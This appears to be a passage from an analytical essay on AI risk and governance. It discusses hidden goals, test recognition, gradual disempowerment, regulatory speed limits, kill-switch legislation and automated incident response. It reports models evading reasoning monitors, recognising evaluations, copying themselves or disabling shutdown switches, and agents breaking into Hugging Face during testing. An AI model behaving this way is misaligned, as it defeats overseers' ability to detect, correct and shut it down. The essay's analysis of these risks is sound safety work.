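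The least certain premise is that training would produce a hidden, long-term aim. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance at about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train systems that pursue goals and are capable of such a plan.

### What a clean record proves

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a trial period in which AI systems do less critical work first. This would expose a system that takes instructions too literally, like the robot sent for paperclips, but it is a much weaker safeguard against a system that can detect when people are checking.

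Human spies have exploited the same process. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, hired Kim Philby in 1940 and put him in charge of its work against the Soviet Union in 1944. He had been a Soviet agent for ten years by then, and his colleagues didn't seriously suspect him until 1951. He got access to secrets by being good at his job. Members of the AI Futures Project also compare hidden disloyalty in AI to espionage, writing that the CIA no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies.

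A clean test record is weaker evidence when the system often recognizes tests. Suppose a system with a hidden aim would reveal it in one out of ten tests that it mistook for real work. If it never recognized a test, it would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests without revealing it. If it recognized 90% of tests, the chance would be about 60%, and if it recognized 99%, about 95%.

Current models recognize at least some tests. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July attack on Hugging Face, and planted an illegitimate way to pass them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it most of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But in about half of its attempts at these tasks, Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it. It may have learned not to cheat, or it may have recognized a trap. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that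 a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Looking inside the system

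Narayanan and Kapoor view deception as an engineering problem, partly because defenders can examine a model's internal workings as well as test it. They add that this advantage depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behavior.

The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is the easiest thing to monitor. OpenAI concluded in September that models like GPT-6 Astra could evade this kind of monitoring. Most of the evidence came from tests in which the company had told the model to do so, so it mainly shows what the model can do on request rather than what it does unprompted. Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

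A model can also think without writing its thoughts down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Reading a model's output may therefore catch fewer problems, so Lindsey's team considers it more urgent to inspect the model's internal activity. The team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of models, but now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already uses monitors based on interpretability research but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

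Narayanan and Kapoor are right that engineers can work on deception, but it is far from clear that detection will keep up. There is much better evidence from 2026 that bears on whether a model could conceal an aim than on whether any model has a long-term aim to conceal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to pass a test, and they had left signs that OpenAI's staff saw and misjudged.

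Limits outside the model help even if nobody can tell what its aims are. A daily cap on payments restricts how much an agent can spend, however long it has been hiding its aims. But if organizations give a system more authority as it proves itself, they will raise the cap after a long clean record, even if the agent is still hiding its aims.

### Harms that add up

A slow harm can also go uncorrected when no AI system is hiding anything. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. An accumulative risk involves smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate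 change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Attackers use hijacked household devices to disrupt power grids. Surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A society might manage any one of these problems, but each leaves it less able to handle the others.

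This kind of damage can lower *T*, the threshold in the response-window formula at which a harm becomes irreversible. If this loss of resilience halves *T*, any growing harm reaches the threshold one doubling earlier. A regulator who tracked only the size of each new incident would miss the change, because the incidents may be no bigger than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the risk of an AI takeover. But they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. They also object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about ordinary companies and governments using AI to advance their own interests.

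### When institutions need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes an argument that doesn't depend on attackers or power-seeking AI. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well, though far from perfectly. People maintain this partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that institutions' dependence on people's work matters more. Employers have to pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

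AI could remove the economy's and the state's need for human labor. If machines did most of the work, wages would no longer give people much influence over what the economy produced. A government could live on taxes from AI companies and use automated police and weapons that never refused an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often have less reason to answer to their citizens.

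They give two reasons why people might not stop the process. It could look like success, because the economy would be growing and people might be getting richer even as they lost influence. A company or country that kept people in charge could also lose to a competitor that didn't. Some remedies could make the problem worse. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

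Norway is an obvious exception to the comparison with oil states. It was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive easy revenue. But Norway still taxes wages and needs its people to work, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. No other country has either, which makes their argument hard to test. The argument also assumes AI will replace most human labor, and in the winter of 2025–26 nearly all US firms said AI hadn't changed their headcount.

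### Why it is hard to withdraw

People can become dependent on AI long before it replaces most labor. In the earlier example of a company whose AI agent pays its invoices, the clerks who used to do the job are still there in the first month, and they could take over the next morning if the agent failed. Five years later the clerks have left, and nobody remembers how the old process worked. If hiring and training replacements takes six months, the company's response time has grown from a day to half a year, even if the agent hasn't changed. Adopting the agent slowly doesn't prevent this, because the company can lose skills just as gradually.

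The skills can also disappear from the wider labor market. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in training for work they think AI will soon do. Replacement workers could then be scarce even before AI can do the job well.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a related problem, lock-in, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse because everyone has built around it. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges. One became the standard largely because the Union victory hastened its spread. Once railways have built their tracks and trains to one gauge, changing it is expensive even if another would work better. Jedlička adds that workers and businesses whose income depends on AI could become a powerful political group with a shared interest in keeping it. A government might then be able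 to withdraw an AI system but face strong opposition if it tried.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone isn't permanent loss of control. People may still have the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes existential only if people have no realistic way to regain control. Most dependence falls well short of this. The company in the example could rebuild its accounts department at some expense, but it could still lose its money during the six months that would take.

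### Elections, courts and markets

Slow harms leave societies time to correct them, and societies often have. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. This practice ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to do much to discourage unsafe AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be worth using.

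Correction could still take a long time, even for highly visible harms. Exploding steamboat boilers were already killing Americans in the 1810s, but Congress didn't pass its first safety law until 1838 or an effective one until 1852.

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils. Real frogs jump out, and Jedlička argues that people would resist too. He objects that both gradual accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers, for example, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The likelihood of resistance is a good objection to any scenario in which people passively accept their decline. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička thinks AI could provoke major social conflict and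 notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that strikes, boycotts and votes work largely because institutions need people's labor and money. If AI reduces that need, people will lose their means of correcting the harm as it grows. They would have to act early, when the evidence of harm was still weak and the benefits of AI were easy to see.

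Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as an example of poor correction. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and critics have blamed them for many social problems. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually trace the crash to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. It is much harder to determine whether a recommendation algorithm contributed to a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree about how much harm these systems do. Competition from TikTok also pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that market forces were arguably not enough and that regulators were slow to act.

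People noticed the possible harm early, but they couldn't agree on its cause or size. Australia began barring children under 16 from major social media platforms in December 2025, more than 19 years after Facebook introduced its news feed. Some of that delay may have been reasonable, since the harm could be smaller than critics believe. But a society that waits for conclusive evidence can use up much of the time it has to respond.

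Members of the AI Futures Project list other problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistant bacteria in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Doctors have known about the problem ever since, and it is still getting worse.

Damage to the ozone layer is the best example of a slow harm that governments acted to correct. In 1974, two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the layer. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. It helped that scientists could trace the damage to a small group of chemicals, and that the relatively few companies making them could develop substitutes.

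Some AI failures will resemble ozone depletion, where people could find the cause and replace it. For example, if a hiring tool from one supplier rejects qualified applicants, investigators can identify the tool and employers can switch to another. A gradual loss of skills or political influence is more like antibiotic resistance, because each person who uses AI benefits immediately, while the harm builds up slowly and mostly affects other people.

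## Whether frictions last, and frictions added on purpose

People who are slow to correct gradual harms need those harms to stay gradual. Whether the harms stay gradual depends on what causes each delay. Some delays come from physics or biology, some from the limits of today's machines, and others from rules and habits that people could change.

### What sets the pace

Engineers normally test concrete for strength 28 days after pouring it. A container ship takes about two weeks or longer to cross the Pacific, wheat takes months to ripen, and a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Intelligence alone can't remove these delays, but most could be shorter. Some cements can carry traffic within hours, a plane crosses the Pacific in half a day, and plant breeders who keep wheat under lamps for 22 hours a day can grow six generations a year. The faster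 methods cost more, so the length of even a physical delay depends partly on what someone is willing to pay.

Automation removes the delays set by technology. Writing software was one of these until recently, but Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. Laboratory work is partly automated. Suppose an experiment takes ten days: three for cells to grow, five for technicians to handle the samples, and two for a manager to sign off. If robots did the handling in a few hours, the experiment would take a little over five days. The cells would still need three days, and the manager's two days would rise from a fifth of the total to nearly two fifths.

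Automation leaves a rule in place but makes it more noticeable and increases what people lose by keeping it. People can also drop a rule very quickly. In March 2020, US officials relaxed the limits on video appointments for Medicare patients. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, these patients' remote visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020. Fear of infection explains much of the demand, but the technology had been available for years.

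| Source of the delay | Examples | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and biology | Transport, curing, growth | Small, though money can often buy a faster method |
| Technology | Robots, laboratory handling, programming | Removes the delay as machines improve |
| Rules and habits | Approval, review, licensing | None directly, but people have more reason to drop the rule |

Few of the frictions that slow AI adoption today are in the first row. Expecting today's frictions to protect people in 20 years is therefore a forecast about robots and regulators, with little support from physics.

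### A friction designed to loosen

Utah is relaxing one of these rules. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot, ending in October 2027, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

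Mistakes take longer to catch with each stage. In the first stage, a physician can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient; in the second, within about a day; and in the last, within a week if the case is in the sample. If a fault affected one prescription in 200, physicians who always recognized it would have a 39% chance of seeing it among the 100 patients in the first stage and a 92% chance among the 500 in the second. If they then sampled 20 prescriptions a week, they would take more than ten weeks on average to find a new, equally common fault.

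That is probably tolerable for acne. The app can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe cases, so the worst outcome is small. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. The same review schedule would be reckless for a drug that could kill someone within a day. Acne treatments also often take weeks to work, a delay the pilot can't remove, so a physician reviewing yesterday's prescriptions can judge the choice of treatment but not its result.

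An earlier Utah pilot suggests that a planned loosening of physician review can take a while. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers renewals of 192 drugs by an AI system from the company Doctronic. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. About three months in, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a practitioner still had to authorize every request. The pilot was still in its first phase when Doctronic published five months of results, summarized in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company's physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, which is a reasonable start but also a good reason to keep physicians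 involved.

Utah describes its approach as temporarily removing regulatory barriers while monitoring the results. Its AI office can't grant an exemption without the agency that regulates the industry. The state's medical board still objected that Doctronic's system would authorize refills independently. In *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's app counts as a medical device that needs federal review.

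### Would businesses keep the checks?

Utah's physicians stay involved because an agreement requires it. Most companies can decide whether to keep a person checking an AI system's work, and that person costs money and slows the work down. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end as an "ever-present temptation". They accept that this makes systems harder to understand and control. But they expect companies to hold back because poorly controlled AI is bad business, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive.

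Their reply works well against frequent errors that the company pays for. Suppose a firm spends $5 to have someone check each order, and an uncaught error costs it $1,000. If AI makes an error in one order out of 100, each check saves $10 on average and is worth keeping. Once AI improves to one error in 1,000, each check saves only $1, so a sensible manager removes it, and may be right to do so for ordinary errors. But the checker might also have caught a rare failure that would cost the firm's customers millions, and improvements in routine work don't make that failure less harmful.

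Companies can therefore have good business reasons to remove a friction just when people have stopped worrying about the system. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize a related exception, in which a company is so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. This could happen, for instance, if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and argue for decentralization as well as safety rules.

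### A speed limit for technology

If businesses remove natural frictions, governments could add artificial ones. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) use a mathematical model to study what kind of limit works best when a regulator knows less than the company it regulates.

In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. A company decides how far to scale it up in each period and can't scale it back down. Scaling up reveals how the technology behaves, but if it turns out to be dangerous, society may be stuck with it. Waiting can also reveal problems, but it delays the benefits of a good technology. The company wants to move faster than society would like, because it receives a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

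The regulator has its own evidence but doesn't know what else the company has learned, how it learns, or exactly how far its interests differ from society's. A simple example, much simpler than the full model, shows the conflict. Say each unit of the technology is worth 1 to society per year if it is good and costs 2 if it is bad, and the chance that it is good is *p*. The expected value of a unit, ignoring anything people might learn later, is

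*p* − 2 × (1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A company that receives all the gains but bears a tenth of the harm expects *p* − 0.2 × (1 − *p*), so it wants to expand whenever *p* is above one sixth.

Now let *p* be 60% and the largest possible scale be 100 units. Everyone learns the truth after a year, either because people have used at least 10 units or, in the last row of the table, because time has passed. The table gives expected totals over two years.

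| Policy | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | −40 | 104 |
| 10 units for both years | −4 | 10 |
| 10 units, then 100 if the technology is good | 50 | 64 |
| No use at all | 0 | 0 |
| No use for a year, then 100 if good, where time alone reveals the truth | 60 | 60 |

The company would choose full scale, which is the worst outcome for society. A permanent cap of 10 units avoids most of the damage but limits the benefit if the technology turns out to be good. Raising the cap as good news arrives is worth far more. If people would learn whether the technology is good without using it, society does better still by waiting a year before any use.

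Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule generalizes this. The regulator caps the speed of scaling at what it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company may go slower without penalty. If the company knows nothing extra, the outcome is as good as the regulator could have achieved directly. If the company has private bad news and holds back, society benefits too, since anything worrying enough to stop such an eager company would worry society more. The rule therefore gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. When the technology has a finite number of levels, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a good reason to rewrite partway.

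A cap chosen for its worst-case guarantee applies even to a company with favorable private information, and a regulator that knew more might do better on average with another rule.

The model also makes the demanding assumptions that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly, and that there is only one company, with no rival abroad. Neither measurement nor enforcement is easy. OpenAI took eleven and a half days in July to notice that its own agents were back on the internet, and an outside regulator with less access could hardly have noticed sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. They think it may still be too early for any policy, and that in hindsight a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature.

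They also note that slower scaling gives people time to build institutions and safety measures, which might make a harmful technology safe. This extends the friction argument to delays added on purpose, and it depends on people using the time.

### Releasing in stages and waiting between models

Of ordinary practices, staged release is the closest to an adaptive speed limit. A developer gives a new model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. If a dangerous failure happens once in a million conversations, it will take about ten days on average to appear among 10,000 testers who each have ten conversations a day. Among 100 million users at the same rate, it would happen about a thousand times on the first day.

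Early access can also help people outside the company prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. But they expect restrictions on access to add a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. The groups most in need of protection, such as schools and small hospitals, may not be among the early testers. Staged release also does nothing about failures that happen before release, such as when agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face.

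Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a delay aimed at that earlier period. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Unlike most frictions, a fixed wait doesn't shrink as AI improves. If a company needs 180 days to develop each new model, waiting 60 days first makes the cycle a third longer. If AI later cuts development to 30 days, the same wait triples the cycle to 90 days. The wait would matter most in the scenario *AI 2027* warns about, where AI rapidly automates AI research. It would matter less if the company could use its older models to do much of the next model's development during the wait.

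Whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is enough depends on how long detection takes. Either wait would have covered the eleven and a half days at OpenAI. The earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks (84 to 112 days), so a 60-day wait would have ended too soon and a 90-day wait might have too. Anthropic found the break-ins within a day or so once it looked, which suggests a required search would help more than extra weeks of waiting.

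The proposal also needs a definition of "much stronger". Without a good one, a company could release a series of slightly stronger models to its researchers and never have to wait. A rival in a country without the rule wouldn't have to wait either. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's wider plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable when an industry leader proposes rules for its industry, but this rule would slow the leaders too, since they are building the much stronger models.

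### A switch that somebody has to use

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents, and the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation.

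The bill would let the department intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) explains this as a model taking a risky action that its developer didn't intend. The July attack seems to fit that description well, but it is less clear what an order would have added. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but it made the serious mistake of letting the test continue after the June warning. An official in Washington would have known even less than OpenAI, and would have had to consult two colleagues before acting.

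Requiring companies to maintain a working off switch is more useful than having the power to order them to use it. OpenAI needed ten days to shut down every version of the model involved, partly because it hadn't found them all. A company that had to keep an up-to-date list of its running models and practice stopping them should be able to do this much faster.

One objection to a kill switch is that an AI system might resist it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models can copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and says researchers have caught models trying all three. A model can't disable a switch outside its reach, such as one that cuts the power to its servers, but that switch wouldn't stop copies on other people's computers. It also couldn't shut down an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

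TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of how companies would keep operating if the government shut down a model they rely on. The more companies depend on a model, the more harm a shutdown does and the longer officials are likely to hesitate. Companies could reduce both the harm and the delay by keeping a second supplier or a manual process ready, though they would have to pay for a backup they might never use.

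### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should rely mainly on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are widely known and a capable adversary can catch up within months. A government set on restricting access would have to keep adding measures, perhaps including licenses for models and limits on what researchers could publish. Even then, a single technical breakthrough that made training cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective.

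A model also often can't detect that it is helping an attacker. Someone planning to steal passwords might ask AI to summarize a person's public profile and then to write a friendly email. Each request is harmless by itself, and only the attacker knows how the two fit together. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses to be where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. These work regardless of which model the attacker used, if any.

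Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the weakness of this approach is that many different bodies have to act well. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate and build early warning systems, and someone must get the information to every hospital and school district. They call the policy response so far underwhelming, and suspect that restrictions look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.

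How serious this weakness is depends on how the organizations are connected. If a warning has to go through a chain of ten organizations and each passes it on 90% of the time, it gets through only 35% of the time. Funding, warning and patching work roughly like this. Filters and browser protections are independent layers, so they tolerate some failures. If an attack has to get past five defenses that each stop half of all attempts, about 3% of attacks succeed, and if one organization's defense stops nothing, about 6% do.

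Restriction and resilience can also work together. A delay of a few months could be very valuable if defenders learned early what to fix, since the median organization took 43 days to patch a flaw that attackers were using. Narayanan and Kapoor support modest measures that give people time to prepare. They object to making restriction the main defense, and their objection is strong as long as open-weight models stay only months behind. But resilience takes years to build, and a society that has neglected it may have no better option in an emergency than to restrict access for a while.

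### Responding in seconds

An automatic response might stop a failure that takes less than a minute, which laws and better-prepared hospitals cannot do. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that responds to an AI agent's mistakes while the agent is working.

Developers write rules for it in plain language. Each rule names the tool that triggers a check, describes what counts as an incident and explains how to respond. In one example, each time the agent runs code, it then checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, makes sure no other sensitive files are exposed and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

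The researchers tested this on a coding agent, an agent controlling a simulated household robot, and an agent that used a web browser. All three ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The system detected more than 90% of the incidents, with these average times:

| Agent | Check | Response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Household robot | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
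| Web browser | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 37.7 seconds |

No human team could match that, but the Slammer worm would have doubled twice in 17 seconds at its initial rate. The system also checks only after the agent has finished a step, which is too late if the step is irreversible. In 18 of the 25 categories of risky coding task, Xiao and colleagues marked repair as inapplicable because nobody could undo the damage. If an agent posts a private file online, the system can at best prevent a repeat by writing a new rule, which took between 36 and 94 seconds on average.

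The agent also has to judge its own behavior. If it misunderstands a situation, it may misjudge the check for the same reason, and an agent that is hiding something could falsely report that nothing is wrong. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person, which would bring back the human delay, or to a second system, which could keep the response fast. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40 to 44% longer.

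Automatic defenses can themselves fail quickly. Generators in Spain that disconnected to avoid damage helped cause the blackout, and CrowdStrike's faulty file was an update to security software. A system like AIR would act on many agents at once if a company used it widely, and some of its responses delete files. It raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks in the tests, but the true rate could still be about 3.5%. At that rate, a company whose agents performed 10,000 tasks a day would have 350 wrongly interrupted daily. AI-written rules could make this worse. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, some were so broad that they increased false alarms, and others called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

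A company can limit the damage by letting the automatic system pause an agent or block its network access, but leaving deletions to a person. Market circuit breakers pause trading in a similar way. The company can also try each new rule on a few agents before applying it to the rest. That would catch many bad rules but leave most agents unprotected during the trial.
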